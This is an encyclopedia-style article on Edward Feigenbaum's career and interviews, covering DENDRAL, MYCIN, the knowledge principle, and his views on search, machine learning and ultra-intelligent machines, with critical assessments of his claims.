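# Edward Feigenbaum's oral histories and late talks on AI's future and effects on society

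## Feigenbaum's work and the record of his interviews and talks

Edward Feigenbaum (born 1936) is an American computer scientist who led the development of expert systems at Stanford University. An expert system is a program that solves problems in one specialty, such as the diagnosis of blood infections, using knowledge its builders obtained from human experts. In 1994 Feigenbaum shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon University. From the mid-1990s on, he gave a lecture and several long interviews about the history of artificial intelligence (AI) and where he thought it was going. Many of his opinions about the field come from a few programs that he and his colleagues built in the 1960s and 1970s.

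### From psychology to smart machines

Feigenbaum gives the fullest account of his career in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), an interview by Nils Nilsson, another AI researcher at Stanford. In January 1956 Feigenbaum was an engineering student at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, taking a small class with the social scientist Herbert Simon. Simon told the class that he and his colleague Allen Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. This was the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems in logic, which still existed only on paper. When the students asked what he meant by a machine, Simon handed out the manual for an IBM 701 computer. Feigenbaum read it overnight and decided to stay at Carnegie for a doctorate under Simon.

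Feigenbaum's thesis was in psychology. Since the nineteenth century psychologists had asked people to memorise lists of nonsense syllables such as DAX and JIR, and had found stable numerical patterns in the results. Simon wanted a program that reproduced these patterns. Feigenbaum's program, EPAM (Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer), started with an empty memory and grew a branching tree of tests. It could tell DAX from JIR with a single test on the first letter, but had to add another test when it met a second syllable beginning with D. The program could recognise a syllable using only enough tests to separate it from the others, but to recite one it needed the whole syllable, which it stored at the end of a branch. As far as Feigenbaum could tell, this was the first time anyone in computer science had grown trees in this way, though he said he never studied the trees for their own sake.

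In 1960 he took a post in the business school at the University of California, Berkeley. While there, he and Julian Feldman put together *Computers and Thought* (1963), an early collection of AI papers, and he lost interest in matching programs to human data. He told Nilsson that he wanted "really smart machines". He had also come to think that the largest part of intelligence was induction, the forming of general hypotheses or models from particular data, and he needed a concrete task to study it with. Early chess programmers had drawn on chess masters and chess books, so he asked who the experts in induction were, and settled on scientists. At a series of Saturday seminars he met Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford, who had a suitable problem in his laboratory. Feigenbaum moved to Stanford on January 1, 1965.

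### DENDRAL and the knowledge principle

Lederberg's group was planning an instrument to look for life on Mars, and was studying amino acids with a mass spectrometer, which breaks up the molecules of a sample and records the masses of the charged fragments. The record, or spectrum, is a row of lines from which the chemist has to work out the structure of the original molecule. Feigenbaum, Lederberg and their colleagues built the program DENDRAL to do this. It took a spectrum and the chemical formula and produced a short list of structures that might have produced the spectrum.

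The formula C2H6O, simpler than anything the team worked on, illustrates the steps. Carbon forms four bonds, oxygen two and hydrogen one, so the atoms can connect in only two ways. In ethanol the oxygen sits at the end of the chain, and in dimethyl ether it sits between the carbons. The generator, a procedure Lederberg had devised, lists every such arrangement exactly once. The program then predicts how each candidate would break up. Ethanol tends to split between its two carbons and leave a fragment of mass 31, while the ether gives its strongest line at mass 45. The program compares these predictions with the real spectrum and keeps the candidates that fit. AI researchers call this method generate-and-test.

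The number of candidate structures grows very quickly with the size of the molecule, so DENDRAL needed heuristics, rules of good guessing that reduce the possibilities to examine. For example, it dropped any partial structure in which two oxygen atoms were joined, along with everything that structure could have grown into, because that bond makes a peroxide and peroxides are unstable. Other rules described which bonds tend to break in the spectrometer. Such rules can greatly reduce the search. A program that faces four choices at each of 20 steps has about a trillion candidates to consider, but if rules of chemistry cut the choices to two at each step, about a million remain. Without those rules, the program would need a computer about a million times faster to search all the candidates in the same time.

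The rules came largely from Carl Djerassi, a leading expert on mass spectrometry, and his team. Feigenbaum recalled that the group deliberately showed Djerassi poor early results. Djerassi would call them stupid, and the group would ask what he knew about mass spectrometry that they did not. They worked through one family of compounds after another this way, including ketones, ethers and compounds containing sulphur. Feigenbaum later used the term knowledge engineering for this kind of work, in which people interview experts and write down what they know in a form a program can use.

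In the spring of 1968, Feigenbaum had to write a paper for a workshop in Edinburgh, and he reviewed about two years of experiments to work out what the project had really done. He told Nilsson that the team had kept adding chemistry to the program, and the more they added, the better its answers became, with the right structure appearing on the short list. The search method stayed simple throughout, and Feigenbaum agreed when Nilsson asked whether the improvement came from knowledge rather than more search. The paper's message was "in the knowledge lies the power", which he described as the great discovery of his career. He later named it the knowledge principle: a program's competence comes mainly from what it knows about its domain, and much less from its method of reasoning. Simon and Newell's General Problem Solver, a prominent AI program of the early 1960s, had relied mainly on its method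 of reasoning. Feigenbaum estimated that it held perhaps two dozen facts about any one domain.

The conclusion looks sound for this one problem, although the experiments were a sequence and not a controlled trial. The team also tuned the program over those two years, and Feigenbaum described no comparison in which the chemistry stayed fixed while the program searched more. But the results improved even though the molecules were getting more complicated, which should have made the results worse. Feigenbaum acknowledged that success on one problem did not show the conclusion held for others: "one DENDRAL doth not a solid piece of science make". His group looked for other domains and also wrote a companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, that derived rules of mass spectrometry from data.

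### The two boxes

The best known of the later programs was MYCIN, which diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and recommended antibiotics. Ted Shortliffe wrote it in the 1970s with help from physicians at Stanford's medical school, while he was studying for both a medical degree and a doctorate in computer science. During that work, Randy Davis, a member of the group, drew a diagram on the blackboard that became the usual picture of an expert system. Its two boxes are the knowledge base, which stores facts and rules about the domain, and the inference engine, which draws conclusions from them and passes the results to the user.

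As an invented example of how the engine works, suppose the knowledge base has a rule that if a patient has a fever and bacteria grow in the patient's blood sample, then the patient has a blood infection. A doctor asks the program whether a certain patient has a blood infection. The engine searches for a rule with that conclusion, finds this one, and must then establish its two conditions. For the fever, it finds another rule, that a temperature above 38 degrees is a fever. No rule concludes anything about temperature, so the program prompts the doctor for it. The doctor types 39, which establishes the fever. The program then requests the blood sample result, the doctor answers that bacteria grew, and the engine concludes that the patient has a blood infection. If the doctor had typed 37, the engine would have dropped the rule without requesting the blood sample result.

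This procedure is called backward chaining because it runs from the conclusion back to the evidence. Forward chaining starts from the evidence and applies whatever rules fit. Both rely on the elementary logical step modus ponens: if A implies B, and A is true, then B is true. MYCIN's real rules were more qualified than the invented example and included numbers for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion, but the chaining worked in much the same way. A person can also read the steps in such a chain, and the group built systems that explained MYCIN's reasoning to its users.

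Davis drew the knowledge base and the inference engine as boxes of the same size, but Feigenbaum told Nilsson that the group later found nearly everything was in the knowledge base. MYCIN had several hundred rules, while the inference engine held little more than modus ponens and the two kinds of chaining, which he summed up as "Aristotle".

The group tested the separation directly. For his doctoral thesis, Bill van Melle removed the medical knowledge from MYCIN, leaving an empty shell named EMYCIN. Feigenbaum and his colleague Penny Nii then tried adding knowledge of a different specialty, the diagnosis of lung disease from the readings of a breathing instrument. They questioned a San Francisco specialist at Stanford for a long afternoon and evening, then visited his hospital every week for two or three weeks to work through his case files, until new cases added little. Within a month they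 had what Feigenbaum considered a very good program, later known as PUFF. The result is good evidence that one engine could serve two specialties, but both tasks were medical diagnosis, and Feigenbaum was judging a program he had helped build.

A harder case shows the limits of the principle. The Defense Department's research agency asked the group to identify Soviet submarines from the sound that underwater microphones picked up. Generate-and-test failed because nobody could list the candidate solutions in advance. The group had to borrow the blackboard, a more elaborate design from speech research at Carnegie Mellon, in which separate pieces of the program post partial conclusions in a shared space and build on one another's. Feigenbaum considered the project a success and credited knowledge for it, maintaining that the blackboard was still only a little logic working upward from the data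 and downward from expectations. The knowledge was indispensable, but he seems to understate the importance of the design, since by his own account the blackboard could use that knowledge and generate-and-test could not.

### The interviews and talks

By about 1990 Feigenbaum no longer wanted to write the funding proposals that kept his laboratory going. The programme page for Entitled Opinions' *Edward Feigenbaum on Artificial Intelligence* gives 1994 to 1997 as his years as Chief Scientist of the US Air Force. He advised its Chief of Staff on science, carried out quick studies and spent much of his time visiting bases. Software was a particular worry in the job, and it shaped the Turing Award lecture he gave in 1995, about getting computers to work from a statement of the goal. He returned to Stanford in 1997 and soon retired from teaching. Most of the interviews date from after that.

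The Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California, recorded the two longest interviews in 2007. Donald Knuth, a Stanford computer scientist and fellow Turing Award winner, conducted the first in April and May, and the museum published it as *Edward Feigenbaum* (2007). Nilsson conducted the other in June. Both men were old colleagues of Feigenbaum's, and Feigenbaum had interviewed Knuth a couple of weeks before. The tone is friendly, and Nilsson shared many of Feigenbaum's views and seldom pressed him. The last part of the Nilsson interview gives more considered opinions than the rest, which is conversation. Nilsson had sent the questions about the state and future of AI beforehand, and Feigenbaum had written out his answers because, he explained, he says things better that way.

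The conversation contains errors. Feigenbaum recalled that an early version of DENDRAL's generator listed 32 possible structures for threonine, which he called the second simplest amino acid, and that many of them were missing from the standard handbook of organic compounds. The second simplest amino acid is alanine, and threonine's formula allows far more than 32 structures, so the figure must be wrong, though the point of the story may well be right. The Nilsson transcript also gets names wrong, and in one place calls the Edinburgh computer scientist Donald Michie "Donald Mickey". The interviews are about the best possible evidence of what Feigenbaum believed in 2007, but only a starting point for establishing dates and numbers.

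An interview printed in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* in 2010 condenses the 2007 recordings, so it should not count as a separate source. Len Shustek edited it, and the catalogue entry for the Computer History Museum's *Feigenbaum, Edward oral history, interviewed by Nils Nilsson* (2007) also credits him as editor of the Nilsson transcript. Separate interviews followed in the next few years. The catalogue entry for the Stanford Historical Society's *Feigenbaum, Edward Albert* (2012) dates its recording to the summer of that year. In *Edward Feigenbaum* (2013), the historian David Alan Grier asked him about his career, Simon and the development of AI.

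In 2014 Feigenbaum appeared on Entitled Opinions, a Stanford radio programme hosted by Robert Harrison, who came to AI from outside the field. The transcript is machine-made and gets many names wrong, including the programme's title, which appears as "In title opinions". The meaning is usually clear, but an odd word may be a transcription error.

The Computer History Museum brought together many of the people behind expert systems in May 2018 and published the sessions as *AI* (2018). One session asked why expert systems declined. Feigenbaum was one of many speakers, several of whom had also built or sold expert systems, so a remark can be credited to him only where the transcript names him as the speaker. He also had a personal stake in the question, since his explanations of what went wrong with the industry are partly about his own companies. *Edward Feigenbaum's Personal Comments on the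 Collection*, his notes on the papers he gave to Stanford, mentions a 1986 disclosure form that lists two expert-systems companies he had started, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp.

Those notes are also useful because he comments on documents in front of him and admits when he remembers nothing about one. They also mention interviews from around 1979 by the writer Pamela McCorduck, who later co-wrote *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book about Japan's computing plans, with him. His own list of interviews, Stanford University's *Oral Histories*, adds one by the historian William Aspray.

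The latest recording of Feigenbaum found so far is from the May 2018 meeting, though a later one may exist. The meeting took place more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, so his recorded judgments about machine learning concern earlier systems.

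## Knowledge, search and learning from data

DENDRAL and MYCIN got most of their knowledge from people. A program might manage without such help by searching so many possibilities that it needs little guidance, or by learning what it needs from data. Feigenbaum discussed both approaches in 2007, 2014 and 2018. He conceded a lot to each, but he never accepted that learning from examples was enough for science.

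### Deep Blue and the case for search

On Entitled Opinions in 2014, Feigenbaum called Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, "a brilliant counter-example" to the knowledge principle. He said that Kasparov relied on recognising patterns and looked at no more than a few thousand alternatives per move, while Deep Blue had rather little chess knowledge and looked at about 250 million. Feigenbaum admitted that the result went against the intuition of people who, like him, believed in knowledge.

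The engineering record suggests that Feigenbaum understated both Deep Blue's search and its knowledge. Slides on the machine's design from the Hot Chips conference give an average of 200 million positions per second. The match rules allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, an average of three minutes per move, which comes to about 36 billion positions per move. Feigenbaum probably remembered a rate per second as a total per move. But the designers treated chip speed as secondary, and planned to build in every evaluation term (a feature that counts for or against a position) they could find in chess books. Hsu (1999) reported in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* that the team even changed the weights of positional features between games of the 1997 match. Feigenbaum liked to think of Simon, who had mined chess books for a program in the 1950s, as the first knowledge engineer, and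 Deep Blue's builders were doing much the same job. The match is good evidence that search can beat an opponent who knows far more, but it doesn't show that search can work without knowledge.

In his 2007 Computer History Museum interview with Nilsson, Feigenbaum used Deep Blue's match against Kasparov to argue that researchers had neglected generate-and-test. He thought they avoided it because they pictured a needle in an immense haystack. Good heuristics could remove most of the haystack, as they had in DENDRAL, and the search might also find "diamonds", solutions nobody had thought of because they lay too deep among the combinations. His example was a move Deep Blue played in the second game, which he said spooked Kasparov for the rest of the match. He recalled Kasparov comparing it to looking into the mind of God. He may have misremembered, since Kasparov's best-known remark about the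 game mentioned Diego Maradona's "hand of God" goal and hinted that people had helped the machine.

His other example was Doug Lenat's program Eurisko. Lenat ran it at night on machines at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, steered its search by hand, and used what it found to win a national war-game championship two years in a row. Feigenbaum concluded that people would have to help with such searches for a long time, because computers would lack the knowledge to prune them.

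He also told Nilsson that AI researchers rarely talked about the growth in available computing power, which had increased by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^8 since the early programs. He did not know whether this increase was significant, because the spaces a program has to search can contain 10^100 possibilities.

A millionfold increase in computing speed lets a chess program that examines every legal move look about four turns further ahead, counting each player's move as one turn. A player has about 35 legal moves, so looking n turns ahead means examining about 35^n positions. The faster computer can look k turns further, where 35^k = 10^6, which gives k = 6/log₁₀35, or about 3.9. If pruning leaves only six moves to examine at each turn, the same calculation gives about 7.7. Six is realistic because Deep Blue's chips used a pruning method called alpha-beta, which skips moves that cannot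 affect the final choice. At its best, alpha-beta reduces the effective number of choices at each turn to the square root of the actual number, and the square root of 35 is about 5.9. But it works that well only if the program examines the strongest moves first, so the program needs some knowledge of which moves are strong.

The increase helps less in a much larger space. Suppose a problem has 100 steps with ten choices at each, which makes 10^100 candidates. A computer that can examine 10^12 of them needs heuristics that leave an average of 1.32 choices per step. A computer a million times faster can use heuristics that leave 1.51. The extra computing makes up for slightly worse heuristics, but it cannot replace heuristics on a problem of this size. Feigenbaum's uncertainty in 2007 seems about right. By 2014 he was more hopeful, and described using large amounts of computation to find new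 combinations of symbolic concepts as part of AI's future.

### Rules from spectra

Djerassi had learned his rules of mass spectrometry by looking at thousands of spectra, and Feigenbaum's group wanted a program that could do the same. Feigenbaum told Nilsson that the program, Meta-DENDRAL, used generate-and-test as DENDRAL had, but generated rules instead of molecules. After several years on DENDRAL, the group knew what form a useful rule took, so the program could list every rule of that form exactly once and use the spectra to discard the bad ones.

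The simple compounds acetone and 3-pentanone illustrate the idea. One candidate rule might be that a molecule breaks next to its carbon-oxygen double bond, and another that it loses the carbon at the end of its chain. For acetone, which has a mass of 58, both rules predict a fragment of mass 43, because the bond next to the double bond is also the last one in the chain. For 3-pentanone, which has a mass of 86, the double-bond rule predicts a fragment of mass 57 and the end-of-chain rule predicts one of mass 71. Its real spectrum has a strong line at 57 and almost nothing at 71, which eliminates the end-of-chain rule.

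Meta-DENDRAL produced a handful of rules for the ketoandrostanes, a narrow family of steroids. The group published them in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* and credited the program only in a footnote. Feigenbaum was proud of the result but modest about it, telling Nilsson that it was "some science", though certainly not general relativity. The group had settled the form of the rules in advance, so the program could fill in a theory of a known kind but not come up with a new kind.

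Tom Mitchell, a student in the group, generalized the method into version spaces, which tracks all the hypotheses that still fit the examples. Feigenbaum first thought this was the start of a line of work, but later decided it had been the end, because machine learning in the 1980s and 1990s became largely statistical. Nilsson reminded him of inductive logic programming, which does derive symbolic rules from examples. Feigenbaum agreed that it counted and said he had forgotten it, perhaps because it had few applications.

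When Feigenbaum heard Tom Mitchell give a major talk on the statistical approach, he asked, "Tom, is that all there is?" He granted that the methods were useful but complained that correlations made weak theories. Einstein, he argued, had thought about structures and expressed them in symbols rather than doing statistical learning on natural phenomena. Feigenbaum also valued symbolic rules because a person could see exactly what the program knew.

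This argument describes how great scientists seem to work, but it does not settle whether a program could reach the same results another way. Simon thought that some famous discoveries, including Kepler's, had taken only simple processing, and he and his students built programs to model them. Feigenbaum recalled that other AI researchers dismissed those models as simplistic, and that a reviewer who had just finished a book on one of the scientists told Simon his account was wrong.

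In 2014 Feigenbaum restated the distinction in terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. He said statistical programs did the fast kind of thinking, recognizing things by perception. He was interested in the slow kind, the work people do on a hard problem over minutes or months, or years in Einstein's case. This fits badly with his own account of the chess match, where he had attributed Kasparov's strength to "superb pattern recognition", which suggests that much of what an expert knows is itself of the fast kind.

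### Gold bars and gold dust

At the Computer History Museum's 2018 meeting, Reid Smith, who had built expert systems at the oil-services company Schlumberger, asked whether anyone in the old days had ever had enough labelled examples for modern machine learning. Feigenbaum replied that they had not. He said his group had wanted "a gold bar" from a doctor, with the expertise and rules of good judgment packaged together. The new systems, he said, worked with "gold dust" and needed 100,000 grains of it and a tremendous amount of computing power.

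Feigenbaum's gold bar of knowledge was PUFF, a program for lung disease with 400 rules and, as he put it, "215 cases, let's say". Peter Friedland, another member of the Stanford group, added that the cases were valuable because the doctor had explained each one, and that 215 cases with only a diagnosis attached would not have been enough. The numbers support Friedland, since nearly two rules per case is far too many to establish from the cases alone. The doctor must have done most of the generalising already, over years of seeing patients. PUFF's knowledge therefore also came from data, but through a person who had generalised from it, as Djerassi had from thousands of spectra.

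Feigenbaum's example of gold dust was a 2017 *Nature* paper on skin disease by Andre Esteva and colleagues. He told the meeting that the system could diagnose skin lesions from iPhone pictures better than doctors. This overstates the result. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* describes the system as performing as well as 21 dermatologists, and *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* rates the two as comparable. In sorting images into three broad classes, the system was right 72.1 per cent of the time and the doctors 65.8 per cent. With nine classes the scores were 55.4 and 54.2 per cent, a difference too small to favour either. The images came from public collections and Stanford's hospital, and outsiders could not reproduce the test because the researchers did not release their data. Feigenbaum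 was right about the amount of data, however. The full set had 129,450 images, about 600 times the number of cases behind PUFF.

His largest concession concerned translation, where a program that learned from examples did better than decades of work by experts writing down what they knew. He said that all the computational linguists working in AI had failed to solve the problem, and that Google solved it with huge numbers of existing translations, including Canadian documents that must appear in English and French. He said this required about a million examples. Herb Schorr, formerly of IBM, pointed out that work on the Canadian texts dated back to the late 1980s.

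Earlier in the session the chairman had asked whether a program could have learned the old expert systems' rules from records of cases and outcomes. Feigenbaum said he did not know, because the theory of why multilayer neural networks work was "not really worked out" and the whole business was "a huge empirical enterprise". The lack of theory is a fair reason not to predict what a network will do, but a weaker reason to prefer expert systems, since Feigenbaum had always called AI an experimental science and had found the knowledge principle by trial.

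### Mixing rules and learning

By 2014 Feigenbaum thought the field needed integrated systems that combined fast and slow thinking, and his favourite example was the self-driving car. About three weeks before the radio interview he had ridden in Google's car around Mountain View. He said it was sensational at recognising pedestrians and cyclists, but people had supplied its knowledge of the town. It could not read the words "keep clear" on the road, and stopped short of that zone because the team had marked it on the car's map. Each new city would need the same work, a problem he called the knowledge bottleneck.

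Shashua (2017), in *The Convergence of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Towards Enabling Autonomous Driving*, described a way around this. Amnon Shashua, a co-founder of Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes cameras and chips for cars, was unimpressed by hand-made maps of Mountain View. Mobileye's cameras detected lane markings, signs and poles as ordinary customers drove past, and sent in about 10 kilobytes of data per kilometre. After about five drives, the software could build a map that let a car locate itself to within 10 centimetres. Such a map is explicit knowledge of the kind Feigenbaum said the car needed, but people only had to decide what the cameras should look for instead of typing in the knowledge themselves.

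Feigenbaum also cited Mobileye in 2018. He said its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, had told the world that cameras were not enough for safe driving, that the car also needed a rule-based system, and that 600 people were writing the rules, soon to be 1,000. Feigenbaum's general point holds up. Shashua explained that a program learning to see can reuse the same recorded data indefinitely, because its guesses do not change the road. But a program learning to drive affects the other cars, so engineers must collect new data each time its behaviour changes, and accidents are so rare that they would need an enormous amount. Mobileye therefore used a mathematical model to rule out accidents and left only the car's goals, such as changing lanes, to learning. In 100,000 simulated merges there were no accidents, and in about 200 a car failed to reach its lane. The absence of accidents mostly shows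 that the software followed the model, which ruled them out by design.

Feigenbaum's figure of 600 rule writers at Mobileye is harder to believe. In Automotive Engineering's *Mobileye on the Road*, Shashua described algorithms that "learn by observing data instead of by programming". Bigelow's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* put the company's staff at roughly 1,500 after Intel bought it, so 600 rule writers would have been 40 per cent of them. By 2022 Mobileye had more than 2,500 people labelling driving data. Feigenbaum may have heard a figure for labellers and mistaken them for rule writers, though that is a guess.

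### Whether learning can build theories

The chairman of the 2018 session summed up by calling hybrids the future of knowledge-based systems. Feigenbaum asked to change "the future" to "a future". He said some problems were still purely symbolic. A scientific theory or a novel had to be constructed, and being able to recognise a good one was not enough to produce one. He called this "deep thinking", a term he had invented to match "deep learning".

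Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, made nearly the opposite case in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and general methods that take advantage of cheaper computing overtake them. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing, and his examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Translation also fits his argument well. So does a remark Paul McJones passed on at the 2018 meeting from an acquaintance in speech recognition, who said the systems got better as the teams got rid of their linguists. Deep Blue fits less neatly, because its builders took so much from chess books.

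The best reply is that human knowledge moved into the design of the networks and the data they learn from. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that image-recognition networks work partly because people designed them to treat an object as the same object wherever it appears in the picture. The data also contained human knowledge, because doctors had diagnosed the skin lesions and human translators had written the Canadian texts.

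This reply is much weaker for Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Brad Allen told the 2018 meeting that later versions learned from scratch by playing against themselves. Paul Harmon added that the program played moves that strong players had considered and rejected, and that players then adopted them. These moves are diamonds in Feigenbaum's sense, and nobody had given the program the knowledge that led to them.

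Feigenbaum could have answered that the Go program had still acquired knowledge. In a 1972 report for the Defense Department's research agency, he had tried to rename machine learning "knowledge acquisition", and in 2007 he counted even a well-chosen weight in a formula as knowledge. Under such a broad definition, the program's success doesn't refute the knowledge principle. But almost any program that performs well after training would then confirm the principle, and it would no longer be a reason to interview experts.

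Go suits a learning program well because its rules settle who won with almost no effort. Mathematics now has something similar in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with Claude, the company's language model. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

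A language model gets its abilities mainly from statistical learning, and a formal proof is purely symbolic. So Feigenbaum was wrong if he meant that statistical learning could not lead to symbolic work of this depth. He may still have been right that the work takes more than recognition, since a model has to reason at great length to produce such a proof.

Pairing a model with a proof checker resembles generate-and-test, though the comparison is the author's, not Feigenbaum's. The model proposes steps and the checker rejects those that do not follow. The checker is stricter than anything in DENDRAL, which could predict only approximately how a molecule would break up. DENDRAL's generator, however, listed every candidate once, which would be impractical for a long proof. Even with only two choices per line, a 1,000-line proof would have about 10^301 candidates, too many for any growth in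 computing to overcome. The model narrows the search by favoring promising steps, as Djerassi's rules did in DENDRAL, and it learned to do this mostly through training.

A proof answers an existing question, whereas a theory often begins with a new question or concept. Learning programs have had some success at finding new concepts. Friedland told the Computer History Museum's 2018 meeting about AutoClass, which Peter Cheeseman developed at NASA. Without labelled examples, it used the rules of probability to decide how many classes the data contained and where the boundaries between them lay. Friedland and his colleagues ran it on an infrared satellite's observations, which scientists had already classified by hand, and astronomers agreed that AutoClass's classes were better than the earlier ones.

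A classification sorts objects without explaining why they differ, so it is not a theory. Neither AutoClass nor the Riemann proof therefore settles Feigenbaum's claim about scientific theories. A closer test of his claim would be to give a model the raw data of a science and withhold the concepts scientists use to explain the data.

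## The route to human-level and ultra-intelligent machines

Feigenbaum wanted more from AI than machines that produce scientific theories. Near the end of the 2007 Computer History Museum interview, Nilsson asked whether researchers still had their "eye on the prize", a phrase from one of Nilsson's papers. Feigenbaum replied that he was one of the prize's greatest champions, and that there were two versions of it. One was the ultra-intelligent computer, which he explained as "AI doing its thing to the utmost". The other was a very complete model of how the human mind processes information, by which he meant how the mind handles symbols, not how the brain works.

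The term "ultraintelligent machine" came from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. Good's 1965 article defined it as a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, and argued that it could therefore design still better machines. Feigenbaum (2003), in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, emphasized science. His machine would offer solutions and theories that no human had reached and that were either correct or interesting enough to test by experiment.

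In 2007 Feigenbaum said the goal might be "100 years from now, or 200 years from now". He had been more hopeful in 2003, when he guessed that the 100th anniversary issue of the *Journal of the ACM*, due around 2053, could publish some of an ultra-intelligent computer's results if researchers seriously attacked the problem. By 2007 he thought hardly any were doing so, which may explain the longer estimate, though he gave it in passing and it was barely a forecast.

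He also called AI the "manifest destiny" of computer science, after the nineteenth-century belief that the United States would expand to the Pacific. He told Nilsson that a computer scientist could have a wonderful life in Denver doing databases, but the goal was the ocean. He complained that younger colleagues had given up on that goal. One had told him that the founders' vision had got the field into trouble, and that progress came "one paper at a time".

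The complaint was only partly fair. In 2017 Google researchers working on the narrow problem of translation designed the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. But much of the later progress came from companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI, whose founders openly aimed to build machines with human-level intelligence or beyond.

### Learning by reading

Feigenbaum's route to the ultra-intelligent computer, as he described it in 2007, comes down to a short argument:

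1. A program that competent needs an enormous amount of knowledge, probably hundreds of millions to billions of pieces.
2. People cannot write that much into a program by hand.
3. People get most of their own knowledge from texts.
4. So computers must learn to read.

The figure was a guess, and Feigenbaum admitted he did not know the exact numbers. MYCIN had several hundred rules, and the largest knowledge base he mentioned, for internal medicine, had about 500,000 pieces of knowledge. Language models support the general idea, since the largest ones learn from trillions of words and can answer questions in almost any field. But they store what they learn in billions of numerical weights, and nobody knows how to count the separate pieces of knowledge in those weights, so the models cannot confirm his figure.

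A rough calculation shows why writing the knowledge by hand looked hopeless. A team writing 400 rules a month, about as many as PUFF needed in total, would take roughly 21,000 years to write 100 million. A thousand teams could do it in 21 years, but they would need about 208 years to write a billion. Hand-coding on this scale is possible in principle but extremely expensive, and the knowledge would go out of date before the teams finished. Today's leading models did not get most of their knowledge this way, although people still write examples for them and grade their answers.

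The claim about texts is the weakest premise. Feigenbaum argued that people study chemistry rather than experience it. That is true of chemistry, but children learn that cups fall and water spills long before they can read, and authors take such things for granted. Feigenbaum conceded that some knowledge comes from experience and apprenticeship. He also told Nilsson that reading in general was a hard problem because it involved all of common sense, but that scientific texts should be easier.

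His argument can survive this, because it only requires that texts contain enough knowledge for a machine, however people acquire theirs. Texts also turned out to contain a great deal of common sense. Few books state that a dropped cup falls, but many stories mention someone dropping a cup and what happened next.

In 2003 Feigenbaum proposed a program that would learn by reading. People would first encode a beginner's understanding of a subject, such as molecular biology, from an elementary textbook. The program would then read the next textbook and add to its knowledge base, while people answered its queries and corrected its misunderstandings. They could supply at most a tenth of the new material, so the work would go about ten times faster. The designers would also have to choose the order of the readings, as a teacher does. Feigenbaum proposed measuring the program's progress against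 the end of a college degree, then a master's and a doctorate. After that, it would keep up with new research with less help from people.

He hoped the Semantic Web, a project to make web pages usable by programs, would save much more work. Page owners would add labels stating what their text meant, and programs would collect the labels into a huge knowledge base for people to edit. Feigenbaum wrote that it would be clear within a decade whether this would work. Page owners did label some things, such as prices and addresses, but the labels never became the knowledge base he described.

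Language models learn from the unlabelled text instead. Suppose the training text includes the sentence "In ethanol the oxygen sits at the end of the chain." The model receives everything up to the last word and assigns a probability to each possible next word. If it gives "chain" only 2 per cent, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. A model that has learned some chemistry predicts chemistry texts better, so over trillions of words the procedure favours weights that capture chemistry. Feigenbaum's program would have turned the same sentence into an explicit entry about ethanol that a person could read and correct.

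He was therefore right that machines would get their knowledge by reading, and that they would find it on the web, but he did not expect them to learn through statistical training. He came close to this idea on Entitled Opinions in 2014, when he explained that language processing had become statistical and that programs now got the meaning of words from the words around them, across billions of pages. But he then said that Google's search involved no understanding. He saw the hopeful sign in Google's knowledge graph, a large store of explicit facts.

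Feigenbaum also seems to have had the order of difficulty wrong. Language models learned from all kinds of text together, rather than mastering scientific texts first and common sense later. He had also counted on designers being able to look inside the program at any time and see what it knew, an advantage that was lost with language models.

### Whether intelligence is general

Feigenbaum hoped for ultra-intelligence but denied that general intelligence existed. In the introduction to *Computers and Thought* he had written about "the general pattern recognition problem". He told Nilsson in 2007 that he no longer believed there was one, because recognising patterns, like most human reasoning, depended on knowledge of a particular domain. When the historian Hansen Hsu asked at the Computer History Museum's 2018 meeting whether this was a matter of principle, Feigenbaum called it "an empirical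 observation". He said that intelligence was almost entirely knowledge, with a little logic at the bottom. As evidence he pointed to the General Problem Solver of the early 1960s and asked whether anyone could name a general problem solver today.

In 2003, Feigenbaum pointed out that from his window at Stanford he could see the medical school and the mathematics department, which had some of the most powerful reasoners in the world. In a medical emergency, he would want his colleagues to rush him to the medical school. The example shows that reasoning is little use without knowledge, but it doesn't rule out a general ability. A brilliant mathematician could probably learn medicine faster than most people, and the ability to learn a new field quickly is what many people mean by general intelligence. Psychologists have also known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well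 on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

If the denial is an empirical observation, evidence against it could include a way of reasoning that made a program much better in many fields without teaching it much about any of them. Since 2024 AI companies have trained language models to work through problems at length, rewarding attempts that reach a correct answer. This training adds few facts, but it has greatly improved the models' mathematics and programming. Feigenbaum could reply that the models learned heuristics, and that heuristics are knowledge. But some of these heuristics, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach, are useful in almost any field, and he thought such general methods unimportant.

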